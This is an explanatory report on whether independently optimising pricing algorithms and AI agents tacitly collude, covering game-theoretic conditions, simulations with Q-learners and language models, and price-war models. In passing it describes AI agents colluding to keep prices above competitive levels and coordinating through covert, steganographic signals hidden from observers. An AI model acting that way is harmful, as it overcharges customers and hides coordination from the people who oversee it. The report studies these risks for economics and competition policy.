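# Whether independently optimising AI agents tacitly collude in shared environments

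## What tacit collusion means and how it is measured

Tacit collusion is cooperation between rival sellers that keeps their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Each seller prices high because the others respond to high prices with high prices and to cuts with cuts. Economists developed the theory from the 1960s on with human managers in mind, and interest in it revived when firms began to use pricing software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 companies that offered a total of 185 pricing algorithms in 2021. Some pricing programs learn by trying out prices, recording what each one earned, and shifting towards the prices that did well. Economists, computer scientists and competition lawyers now ask whether such programs come to cooperate with rivals'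 programs without being instructed to, but they do not always mean the same thing by "collusion".

### Independent agents in a shared environment

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) imagines two online booksellers with the same stock. The manager of one shop adopts a learning program to set prices, with little idea of how it works and without knowing that the other shop's manager has recently adopted one too. Profits dip slightly at first, then prices and profits rise together, and both managers separately decide to keep the software. The example contains the main elements of tacit collusion, though Harrington presents it as a postulate and leaves open how easily it could happen in a real market.

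"Independent optimisation" means that the two programs work for different owners, each is rewarded only for its own shop's profit, they exchange no messages, and each one's actions affect the other through a shared environment. For example, when the first shop cuts a price, the second loses customers even though its own price hasn't changed.

The shared environment makes the problem hard. A program that estimates demand for its books is estimating demand at the rival's current prices, and those prices change as the rival's program learns. The simplest way to run learning algorithms in such a market makes no special allowance for this. Each program treats its rivals' past prices as one more variable that it observes, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*. Computer scientists call this independent learning.

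The agents don't even need to see one another's actions. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulate four power generators that bid to supply a grid. After each round, a generator sees its own output and profit and the electricity price at every point of the network, but not the others' bids. Each bid can still affect the prices the others receive.

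### Agreements, hidden signals and high prices

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) defines explicit collusion as anti-competitive conduct that rests on an explicit agreement. The law defines an agreement more narrowly, and courts have usually wanted evidence of an overt act of communication. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, applies the term to AI agents that discuss their strategy openly. In covert collusion, which the report calls steganographic, agents communicate through a channel that an observer would overlook, such as the choice of words in a message or the size and timing of a bid. In tacit collusion, agents send no messages and adapt to each other based only on the actions they observe.

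The boundary between a hidden signal and a tacit response is not sharp. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey, warns that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may break down for agents whose communication takes very different forms from ours. It adds that a common cause can correlate two agents' decisions without any communication between them. For example, two shops that run copies of the same model might raise their prices on the same day for that reason alone. In pricing, a rough distinction is still possible. A price whose last two digits encode a proposal is a signal, while a price cut that rivals match because it took their customers affects them only through the market. Intent is of limited help in drawing this distinction because, as the survey notes, it is hard to ascribe an intention to collude to something as basic as a trading algorithm.

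High prices can also arise without collusion. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor above the competitive level. If they succeed, their customers pay too much, even though every firm may be competing as hard as the law allows.

### Outcome or strategy

Harrington therefore defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. A simple example is to charge the high price as long as every other firm has done so, and to drop to the competitive price once any firm has cut its price. These strategies produce high prices, but Harrington does not call the high prices themselves collusion.

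Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition and use an earlier simulation to show what can go wrong without it. In that simulation, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that learning algorithms restricted their output, which raises prices, and called the result collusion. But algorithms that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more. Without memory, they could not punish a rival's last move, and later punishment could not deter them because they ignored the future. Calvano and colleagues reasonably infer that the algorithms may simply have failed to find their best strategy. They add that a firm would soon drop a program that grossly fails to optimise, so competition authorities have little reason to focus on high prices that arise this way.

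Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, also hold that a colluding strategy must at least depend on what happened earlier. They criticise machine-learning papers for often using "collusion" to mean any price above the competitive benchmark. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou agree that elevated profits alone do not establish collusion. In their simulated grid, only some of the supracompetitive outcomes clearly showed behavioural signs of tacit collusion.

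The other side focuses on harm to customers. Abada and co-authors, quoted by Bichler and colleagues, argue that the harm "comes from supra-competitive prices" and not from the rule or the learning algorithm behind them. Bichler and colleagues accordingly use "algorithmic collusion" for persistently high prices that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Concern about such prices has some theoretical support. In the model of *Learning to Charge More* (2025), sellers that use Q-learning, a method explained below, settle on supracompetitive prices with positive probability and stay there forever, and the strategies that keep prices high need not include punishment. This also casts some doubt on the practical point of Calvano and colleagues, since a manager who sees good profits has little reason to suspect the program, even if it optimises poorly.

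Some papers avoid the dispute over what counts as collusion by using more than one term. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, use "collusive outcome" for the price a cartel would choose and "collusion" for Harrington's mechanism. Their model rules out every channel for that mechanism, yet it repeatedly returns to the collusive outcome. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, considers a repeated pricing game in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and the other runs an algorithm that learns the best response to the demand it meets. Both earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue, where competition would have left them almost nothing, and neither threatens the other. Hartline denies that this is collusion, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and the second has only done what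 any good pricing algorithm does. He calls the result non-competitive, a broader category that includes every equilibrium of the repeated game that is not also an equilibrium of a single round.

The outcome, meaning prices, is enough to measure what buyers lose, but whether high prices will last depends on the sellers' strategies. If the prices rest on a learning error, one seller with a better optimiser should be able to undo them, whereas under effective retaliation the high price is already each seller's best choice. In practice, the difference can be small. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, ran a more elaborate kind of learning algorithm in the two-seller market described below. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-period price change unprofitable, which meets the strategy definition. Where high prices lacked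 such support, some deviation did pay, but typically by hundredths of a percent, so a better optimiser would have gained almost nothing.

A *supracompetitive price* is any price above the equilibrium price that sellers would reach if they competed only once. In *tacit collusion*, rivals keep their profits above the competitive level, without agreement or communication, by using strategies that reward high prices and punish undercutting. Tacit collusion leads to supracompetitive prices, but these can also have other causes.

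### The standard test market

Many of the experiments on this question use one simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues chose because economists had already fitted its demand model to many industries. There are $n$ sellers with one product each. Customers buy one of the products or buy nothing. If seller $i$ charges $p_i$, the quantity it sells is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

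Economists call this logit demand. Here $a$ is a product's quality, set to 2, and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing, set to 0. The parameter $\mu$, set to 0.25, measures how different customers find the products. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes and the cheapest seller makes all the sales. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the seller's profit in a round is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$.

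With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93. Even without colluding, sellers can charge 47% above cost, because their products differ and each keeps some customers when it charges slightly more than its rival. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives the benchmarks for four sellers as 1.33 and 2.05. The extra rivals lower the competitive price, while the wider choice of products lets a joint monopolist charge more. The gain from collusion is therefore larger than with two sellers, with profit per seller rising from 0.08 to 0.20. The gain from undercutting is larger too. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34, and each of the others earns 0.08.

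Most of the arguments can be followed using a smaller version of the two-seller market, in which each seller chooses between only the monopoly price (1.925 to three decimals) and the competitive price (1.473). The table shows A's profit in one round, followed by B's, which this report calculated from the demand formula.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
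| **A prices low** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

For example, the entry in which A undercuts comes from exponential terms of about 8.23 for A, 1.35 for B and 1 for buying nothing, which add up to 10.58. A therefore sells 8.23/10.58, or 0.778, at a margin of 0.473 and earns 0.368. B has a higher margin, 0.925, but sells only 0.128 and earns 0.118.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In symbols, if $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $x_i^*$ its strategy and $x_{-i}^*$ the strategies of everyone else, then $u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*)$ for every alternative $x_i$. The top left cell of the table fails this condition, because either seller could move from 0.337 to 0.368 by cutting its price. The two cells with unequal prices also fail, because the seller with the higher price could move from 0.118 to 0.223 by cutting it.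 The only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the low price, since a seller that raised its price alone would earn less. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sellers would be better off in the top left cell but neither has a reason to raise its price in a single round.

The two-price table understates how much a seller can earn from a well-chosen price cut. If a rival charges 1.925, a seller free to choose any price would charge about 1.66, not 1.473, and would earn 0.412 (own arithmetic again). The table still gives the correct equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues cite an older result that the logit market has only one equilibrium, even when sellers can choose any price.

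To compare markets, Calvano and colleagues put average profit on a scale between the two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. This profit index is 0 when both sellers in the table price low and 1 when both price high. When one undercuts the other, average profit is 0.243 and the index about 0.17. The scale makes sense, as Calvano and colleagues note, only if the sellers give enough weight to future profits for the monopoly price to be sustainable at all.

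The index can also miss very high prices because it measures profit rather than price. If both sellers charged 2.35, they would lose so many customers that each would earn 0.223, which equals the competitive profit to three decimals. The index would then be 0 even though the price was far above the monopoly price (own arithmetic). At still higher prices, the index turns negative. Lee therefore reports a second index that uses prices instead of profits. Neither index identifies the sellers' strategies. A value of 0.8 is evidence of supracompetitive prices, but those prices could result from retaliation, learning errors or a seller committing to a high price on its own.

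### Q-learning

The learning algorithms in these experiments start without the demand formula and without the profit table. Most of the early work used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In a pricing game the action is a price, and the state is usually the set of prices from the last round. The two-price market thus has four states and two actions, and a Q-learner keeps eight numbers. With the fifteen prices that Calvano and colleagues allow, it keeps 3,375. After each round the algorithm revises a single one of them:

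$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left(\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right)$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and new evidence, which is the profit just earned, $\pi_t$, plus the discounted best value currently on record for the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the new evidence. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next round's profit relative to this round's.

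To illustrate this with invented starting values, suppose both sellers priced high last round and A now undercuts. A's current estimate of the value of undercutting in that state is 6.0, and the cut earns A 0.368. The best estimate in the resulting state is 5.0, the learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. The revised estimate is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.368 + 0.95 × 5.0), or about 5.87. The cut earned more than the 0.337 that a high price would have brought, but its estimated value fell because it led to a state with poorer prospects.

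An algorithm that always took the action with the highest estimate might never learn that another was better, so Q-learners also explore. Usually, the algorithm picks a random price with some small probability and the price with the highest estimate otherwise. Calvano and colleagues start with entirely random choices and let the probability of a random choice decline towards zero.

Q-learning has been proven, under certain conditions, to find the best policy for a single learner in an environment that does not change. No such general proof covers two Q-learners, A and B, in one market. While A is learning the value of undercutting B, B's response to being undercut is still changing, so A's estimate averages in evidence from strategies B no longer uses. They may never settle on fixed strategies, and if they do, neither strategy is necessarily a best response to the other. Calvano and colleagues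 therefore test in each simulation whether the strategies have settled and whether they are best responses. They wait until neither algorithm's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds, then compute each algorithm's best response to its rival's final strategy.

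## How repeated play can sustain high prices without an agreement

In a single round of the two-price market, the high price is not an equilibrium, because a cut raises A's profit from 0.337 to 0.368 and B has no chance to respond. If the same sellers compete again the next day, B can respond, so A has to weigh today's extra profit against what B's response will cost it. A seller that cares only about its own profit may then keep its price high.

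For this to work, sellers must observe something about each other's past prices and care about future profits. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study algorithms that learn to avoid any price that would almost always have earned less in the same round than some other price. They prove that two such algorithms in the logit market end up within two grid steps of the competitive price in nearly every round, even if they remember recent prices. The proof does not cover Q-learning, because Q-learning's estimate for a price cut includes the value of the state that the cut leads to.

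### The condition for permanent retaliation

In the simplest retaliatory strategy, which economists call a grim trigger strategy, a seller prices high until anyone departs from the high price and charges the competitive price forever after. Suppose that B follows it and A is considering a cut. Let $\pi^C$ be A's profit per round at the collusive price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the round in which it undercuts, $\pi^N$ its profit at the competitive price and $\delta$ the discount factor. If A never cuts, its discounted profits add up to

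$$\pi^C + \delta \pi^C + \delta^2 \pi^C + \dots = \frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta}$$

If A cuts, it earns $\pi^D$ once. From the next round on, B charges the competitive price, A's best reply is to do the same, and A's total is

$$\pi^D + \frac{\delta \pi^N}{1-\delta}$$

A has no reason to cut if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ turns this into $\pi^C \ge (1-\delta)\pi^D + \delta\pi^N$, and solving for $\delta$ gives

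$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^N}$$

A gains nothing by cutting its price later instead, since it faces the same comparison in every round. B's threat to punish is also credible, because once both sellers charge the competitive price, neither can do better by charging anything else. Strategies that remain best replies after every possible history, including histories that never arise if everyone complies, form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

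*Learning to Charge More* proves, under its assumptions, that sellers can sustain permanent retaliation while remembering only the last round. After a price cut, both sellers charge the competitive price. In each later round, they see that the last prices were competitive and charge the competitive price again. A Q-learner's table can therefore represent the strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, wrote punishment rules by hand into tables of the standard size and found that the rules fit exactly. This does not show whether Q-learners would learn such rules.

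The table applies the condition to the monopoly price in three versions of the logit market. The calculations in it and in the worked figures that follow are this report's own.

| Market | Collusive profit | Best profit from a cut | Competitive profit | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, any price | 0.3375 | 0.4117 | 0.2229 | 0.39 |
| Four sellers, any price | 0.2011 | 0.3551 | 0.0815 | 0.56 |
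| Two sellers, two prices | 0.3375 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 | 0.21 |

With two sellers, the most profitable cut is to a price of about 1.66, and the threshold is 0.0742/0.1888, or 0.39. Calvano and colleagues likewise put it at about 40%. With four sellers, the most profitable cut is to about 1.605. A seller that undercuts three rivals takes customers from all of them, so its profit rises by 77%, compared with 22% with one rival. The punishment costs it about the same per round in both markets, so four sellers must be more patient than two to sustain high prices.

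The last row shows how much the available prices matter. If sellers can choose only the two prices in the table, a seller that wants to undercut must drop to 1.473. This is lower than the 1.66 it would choose freely and reduces its margin on every sale, so the gain from undercutting shrinks from 0.074 to 0.030. Collusion looks easier only because the most profitable cut is unavailable. The simulations of Calvano and colleagues largely avoid this problem because one of their fifteen prices is within a cent of 1.66.

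All three thresholds are low. If the interest rate is 5% a year and sellers reprice daily, the discount factor is above 0.999, and the standard simulations use 0.95. Slower detection raises the required discount factor. If B needs ten rounds to notice a price cut, A earns the higher profit ten times before the punishment starts. Then $\delta^{10}$ must reach 0.39, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.91.

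Sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still sustain a lower one. At a price of 1.70, roughly halfway between the two benchmarks, the profit index is 0.71, because profit changes little near its maximum. A seller can gain at most 0.017 by cutting its price from 1.70, and permanent retaliation deters that cut at any discount factor above about 0.17.

### Forgiveness, harsher punishments and tit-for-tat

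Permanent retaliation is fragile. If each of two sellers sets a wrong price by accident in 1% of rounds, the high price lasts about 50 rounds on average and then never returns. Sellers could instead punish a cut for a fixed number of rounds, $T$, and then go back to the high price. This deters cuts if

$$\pi^D - \pi^C \le (\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T)(\pi^C - \pi^N)$$

With two sellers free to choose any price, one round of punishment works if the discount factor is at least 0.65, two rounds work from 0.45, and permanent punishment works from 0.39. With four sellers, a single round of competitive pricing is never enough, because the cheater loses 0.120 from it after gaining 0.154 from the price cut. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.74.

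Sellers with many prices to choose from can carry out long punishments without a long memory. They need to know when to stop, and they can use the prices themselves to track how far the punishment has progressed, for example by raising them back up in steps. Calvano and colleagues similarly suggest that a rich set of prices may substitute for a long memory.

Punishments can also be harsher than competition. Suppose that after any cut both sellers charge 1, which is their cost, for one round and then return to the monopoly price. If either seller refuses to take part, they repeat the punishment round. The punishment costs a cheater a full round's profit of 0.337, so it deters cuts at discount factors as low as 0.22. A seller that refused to take part would earn at most 0.069 in that round, by charging its best price against a rival selling at cost, and would delay its return to a profit of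 0.337. Above 0.22, it prefers to comply. The threshold of 0.39 therefore applies only to one kind of punishment. In the standard simulations, however, the lowest available price is about 1.43, so the algorithms cannot punish this harshly.

In tit-for-tat, a seller starts with the high price and then copies its rival's last price. The next table compares it with the other strategies in the two-price market.

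| Strategy | Lowest discount factor that deters cuts | After one accidental cut | Does the punisher want to punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 0.21 | Low prices forever | Yes |
| One round of low prices, then forgiveness | 0.27 | High prices return after the punishment round | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.21 | The sellers take turns undercutting | No |

A can try to exploit a tit-for-tat rival in two ways. It can price low permanently, which earns it the same profits as under permanent retaliation, so the threshold is again 0.21. Or it can cut its price once and then return to the high price, accepting B's cut in response. This gains A 0.030 in the first round and loses it 0.219 in the second, so it is profitable only if the discount factor is below about 0.14. The permanent cut sets the threshold because it remains profitable up to a higher discount factor.

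Suppose both sellers play tit-for-tat and A undercuts once. In the next round, A copies B's last price and returns to the high price, while B is supposed to retaliate. If B retaliates, the sellers take turns undercutting each other and B's profit alternates between 0.368 and 0.118. If B ignores the cut, it earns 0.337 in every round, which is better at any discount factor above 0.14. B therefore does better by not punishing whenever the sellers are patient enough to collude. In that case, tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. A single accidental cut also reduces the profit index from 1 to about 0.17 until another accident breaks the alternation.

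### What the folk theorem establishes

These examples illustrate a more general result. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the basic version for discounted games to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. They do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, by returning permanently to that stage-game equilibrium after any deviation. The monopoly price in the logit market is one such outcome.

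Fudenberg and Maskin's own theorem covers more outcomes because it allows harsher punishments. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{x_{-i}} \max_{x_i} u_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

With two players, every feasible pair of average payoffs above the minimax levels is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The proof uses punishments much like the round of selling at cost. After a deviation, each player holds the other to its minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original path. If either player deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again.

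For three or more players, the theorem also requires a condition that Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. Roughly, the players' payoffs must be able to vary separately, so that players who punish another can be rewarded without rewarding the player they punished. The theorem can fail without this condition. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can hurt one player without hurting all three. The minimax level is 0, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, however patient they are. Pricing markets meet the condition because a seller that cuts its price raises its own profit and lowers its rivals'.

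The theorem allows so many equilibria that it is weak as a prediction. If sellers in the two-price market are very patient, both pricing high forever is an equilibrium, and so is both pricing low forever. In another equilibrium, A undercuts in every fifth round and B accepts this, because A's average profit of 0.344 and B's of 0.294 both exceed the 0.223 that each would earn under competition. In the market with all prices, some equilibria give the sellers less than the competitive profit. The theorem does not rank these outcomes. It also assumes that the players already hold strategies that form an equilibrium, so it does not explain how two independent agents might acquire such strategies or which ones they would acquire.

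Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that subgame-perfect equilibrium places virtually no restriction on what players do over a finite part of an infinitely repeated game, so watching sellers for a while does little to narrow down the possible equilibria. Any prediction about learning agents therefore has to come from how they learn. The theory also assumes that sellers play the same stage game in every round, which fails if today's prices change tomorrow's stock or customer base.

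### A known last round

All of this assumes that there is always a next round. Suppose instead that both sellers know they will meet exactly 100 times. In round 100 no later punishment is possible, so both charge the competitive price. In round 99 they know that round 100 will be competitive whatever they do, so a price cut carries no penalty and both charge the competitive price again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so neither seller ever charges the high price. Economists call this method backward induction.

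The argument depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium, as the logit market does. In the notation of the demand formula, with $c$ for the unit cost, Nisan and Zerah's equation for the equilibrium price is

$$p^* = c + \mu\left(1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{(a_0 - a + p^*)/\mu}}\right)$$

and the standard parameters give 1.473. If a stage game has several equilibria, some better for the players than others, the players can use the choice among them in the last rounds as a reward or a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin cite results of this kind, in which collusive outcomes survive in games of known length.

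A little doubt about the rival can have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Maskin consider players who each think there is a small chance that the other is "crazy", meaning committed to cooperating until someone deviates, no matter which round it is. Suppose each seller in the two-price market puts this chance at 5% and does not discount the future. Following their argument, a seller does better to keep its price high than to cut it as long as at least 43 rounds remain, even if it expects an ordinary rival to undercut at once. In a game of 1,000 rounds, collusion could last for most of the game. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people also tend to cooperate in long games of known length, according to experiments and anecdotal evidence.

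The unravelling cannot start if sellers do not know which round will be the last. If the game continues after each round with probability $\rho$, the effective discount factor is $\rho$ times the seller's ordinary discount factor. For two sellers with no other impatience, a continuation probability of 0.39 would be just enough to sustain high prices, even though the game would last only 1.6 rounds on average. A seller's incentive to keep its price high depends on the chance of another round when it is tempted to undercut. Lee told the language models in his pricing experiment that the game would last an unknown number of rounds, although he ran every market for 200.

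Simple learning agents may not need uncertainty about when the game ends to sustain high prices. A Q-learner whose state contains only the last round's prices cannot base its price on the round number, so it cannot carry out backward induction even if its owner knows the closing date.

### Price wars when nobody has cheated

When sellers can see each other's prices, an effective threat of punishment is never carried out, because it deters them from undercutting each other. An outsider sees only steady high prices. If sellers cannot see each other's prices, the bookshop cannot tell whether a drop in its sales comes from a secret discount at the other shop or from a slow week.

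*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem in a market where firms choose how much to produce. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not the other firms' output. The price depends on total output and on random demand shocks that no firm observes directly. The firms keep the price up by restricting output until the price falls below a trigger level. They then produce competitive quantities for $T-1$ rounds before restricting output again.

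If $F$ is the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a normal round, the value of taking part is

$$V = \frac{\pi^N}{1-\delta} + \frac{\pi^C - \pi^N}{1 - \delta + (\delta - \delta^T)F}$$

The first term is the value of competing forever, and the second is what collusion adds. A firm that secretly produces more earns a higher profit in the current round, but it raises $F$ and so makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance, and no firm overproduces. Price wars still break out, because demand is sometimes weak enough to push the price below the trigger.

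The firms in this model know that nobody has cheated. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each firm could overproduce without risk and would do so. Once the war starts, competitive output is each firm's best reply to the others, so no firm has a reason to hold back. Price wars reduce profits, and Porter showed in related work that the firms do best to restrict output less than a monopolist would, so that they need fewer and shorter wars.

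Green and Porter illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical industry in which the weekly price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger and a price war lasts ten weeks. A price war then starts about once a year, and the industry spends a fifth of its time in one. These values are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. In Green and Porter's model, price wars are part of how the cartel works, so repeated price wars don't prove that a market is competitive, although they were usually taken as signs that a cartel had collapsed and competition had returned on its own.

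Green and Porter assume that firms set up this scheme by explicit agreement. They accept that it could arise tacitly but think this less natural, because the scheme is complex and requires close coordination. Learning algorithms make the tacit version more plausible. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) found similar price wars among Q-learners that had no agreement, after both deviations and bad demand shocks. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study a related problem in which firms see one another's sales but not their prices, which is closer to a market with secret discounts.

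### Finding the same price

Even patient sellers who can see each other's prices have to settle on one of the many prices that the folk theorem allows. Suppose A charges 1.93 and retaliates permanently against any other price, while B does the same at 1.89. Either strategy would work well against a copy of itself, but when A meets B, each treats the other's first price as a deviation, and both charge the competitive price from then on. An explicit agreement could prevent this by specifying the price. Tacitly colluding sellers need another way to arrive at the same price and the same understanding of what counts as a cut.

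Sellers can converge on a focal point, a price that stands out for reasons unrelated to profit, such as a round number or last season's list price, because each expects the others to notice it too. Lee points out that finding a common focal price and predicting how rivals will respond to a deviation should both be easier among sellers that use the same decision rule. Differences in cost or quality make coordination harder because the sellers prefer different prices.

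Another possibility is price leadership, in which one seller sets its price first and the others follow. As Lee recounts, the economist Jesse Markham distinguished in 1951 between leadership by a dominant firm and "barometric" leadership, in which rivals treat one firm's announced price as a signal to coordinate on. Rotemberg and Saloner showed in 1990 that leadership can also emerge in a repeated game without anyone assigning the role, as a way for firms with different information to sustain collusion.

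If both sellers in the two-price market are charging the competitive price and A raises its price alone, A's profit for that round falls from 0.223 to 0.118. If B follows in the next round, A gains 0.115 per round from then on and recovers the loss within one round. But B earns 0.368 in the round before it follows, so each seller would prefer the other to go first, and both may wait. Followers can also keep earning more than leaders after prices have risen. In a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and co-authors, a group of leading firms holds back output to keep the price up, while the firms outside the group sell as much as they like at that price and each earn more than a leader does. Lee reports a similar pattern among language models, in which the model that raised prices most reliably earned less than the models that priced a few cents below it.

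## What changes when actions alter the environment: nonzero-sum stochastic games

In a repeated game, a seller's past prices may change how its rival behaves, but not what any pair of prices would earn today. In many markets, past actions also change what the sellers can earn. A bookshop that sells its last copy of a book today has none to sell tomorrow, so its rival has the customers to itself. Game theorists describe such situations as stochastic games, in which the players' joint actions change a state, possibly at random, and the state affects what they can earn. The game is nonzero-sum if one player's gain need not be another's loss. Pricing games are nonzero-sum because high prices can benefit both sellers at their customers' expense.

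### The parts of a stochastic game

Suppose shops A and B each stock at most one copy of a rare book. Each morning, a shop with a copy charges the high price (1.925) or the low price (1.473), and one customer arrives. The demand formula now gives the probability that this customer buys from each shop. A shop with an empty shelf receives a new copy overnight with probability one half. The table matches this example to the standard definition of a stochastic game in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022).

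| Part of the game | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Players | $i = 1, \dots, n$ | Shops A and B |
| States | $s$ | Who has a copy: both, only A, only B or neither |
| Actions | $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ | The prices that the shops charge |
| Transition probabilities | $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | The chance of each stock position tomorrow, given today's stock and prices |
| Rewards | $r_i(s, a)$ | Each shop's expected profit today |
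| Discount factor | $\delta$ | The weight on tomorrow's profit |

The full definition also specifies how the first state arises. Here, both shops start with a copy.

If both shops have a copy and price high, each sells with probability 0.365. If A undercuts, it sells with probability 0.778 and B with probability 0.128. Undercutting therefore raises A's chance of starting the next day with an empty shelf from 18% to 39%. If deliveries always arrived overnight, both shelves would be full every morning and the example would be a repeated game, which is a stochastic game with only one state.

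Changes in stock can remove the incentive to undercut. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and B prices high whenever it has a copy, whatever A does. When both have stock, a one-day cut raises A's expected profit that day by 0.030 but lowers its later profit by 0.116 (own arithmetic). If A sells a copy cheaply today, it cannot sell that copy at the high price on a day when B is out of stock, which would bring an expected 0.531. A therefore prices high too. An observer who took the one-round price of 1.473 as the benchmark would call these prices supracompetitive, although scarcity explains them and neither shop rewards or punishes its rival.

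### Equilibrium in every state

A strategy that depends only on the current state, and not on the date or the earlier history, is a stationary Markov strategy. If all players use such strategies, written $x$, player $i$'s discounted profit from state $s$ onwards satisfies

$$V_i^{x}(s) = r_i(s, x(s)) + \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, x(s))\, V_i^{x}(s')$$

where the rewards and probabilities are averages if the players randomise. The strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative $x_i$,

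$$V_i^{x^*}(s) \ge V_i^{(x_i,\, x_{-i}^*)}(s)$$

This is the Nash condition applied separately in each state, including states that play never reaches. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes subgame perfection as an equilibrium condition that holds in every state of the game.

The alternative strategies in the definition depend only on the state, but a player could not do better by using more of the history. If B reacts only to the current state, nothing else about the past helps A predict B's behaviour or A's own future profits. A Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore also subgame-perfect, but not every subgame-perfect equilibrium is Markov perfect, because its strategies might use information that the state leaves out, such as how many rounds of a punishment remain.

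In the bookshop example, pricing high whenever a shop has stock is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Pricing low when both shops have stock and high when only one does is also an equilibrium, but only barely, because a shop that raised its price against a low-pricing rival would lose just 0.002 in total.

### Remembered prices as a state

In the two-price market without stock, the last round's prices can serve as the state, as they do for Q-learners, even though the same prices always bring the same profits. The transition rule is then deterministic, with each round's prices becoming the next round's state. An agent whose strategy depends only on the current state can retaliate, because the state shows whether anyone has just undercut.

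The table gives three strategies for this game, with both sellers using the same strategy in each case. The totals are A's discounted profits at a discount factor of 0.95 (own arithmetic).

| | Always price low | Permanent retaliation | One-round punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price after both priced high | Low | High | High |
| Price after one undercut the other | Low | Low | Low |
| Price after both priced low | Low | Low | High |
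| Total profit from the "both high" state | 4.46 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Total profit from the "one undercut" state | 4.46 | 4.46 | 6.64 |
| Total profit from the "both low" state | 4.46 | 4.46 | 6.75 |
| Lowest discount factor for equilibrium | 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

All three are Markov perfect equilibria of the same game. If B always prices low, A gains nothing by pricing high, because B would not respond. If B retaliates permanently, cutting the price in the "both high" state earns A 4.60 in total (0.368 once, then 4.46 discounted by one round), while keeping it high earns 6.75. Two agents with identical memories, profits and patience can therefore end up at either price.

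Sellers can also sustain retaliation if one of them moves second. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* describes five classes of Nash equilibrium for strategies that depend only on the previous round of a two-action game, including one in which both players always cooperate. All five remain equilibria when one player sees the other's action before choosing its own.

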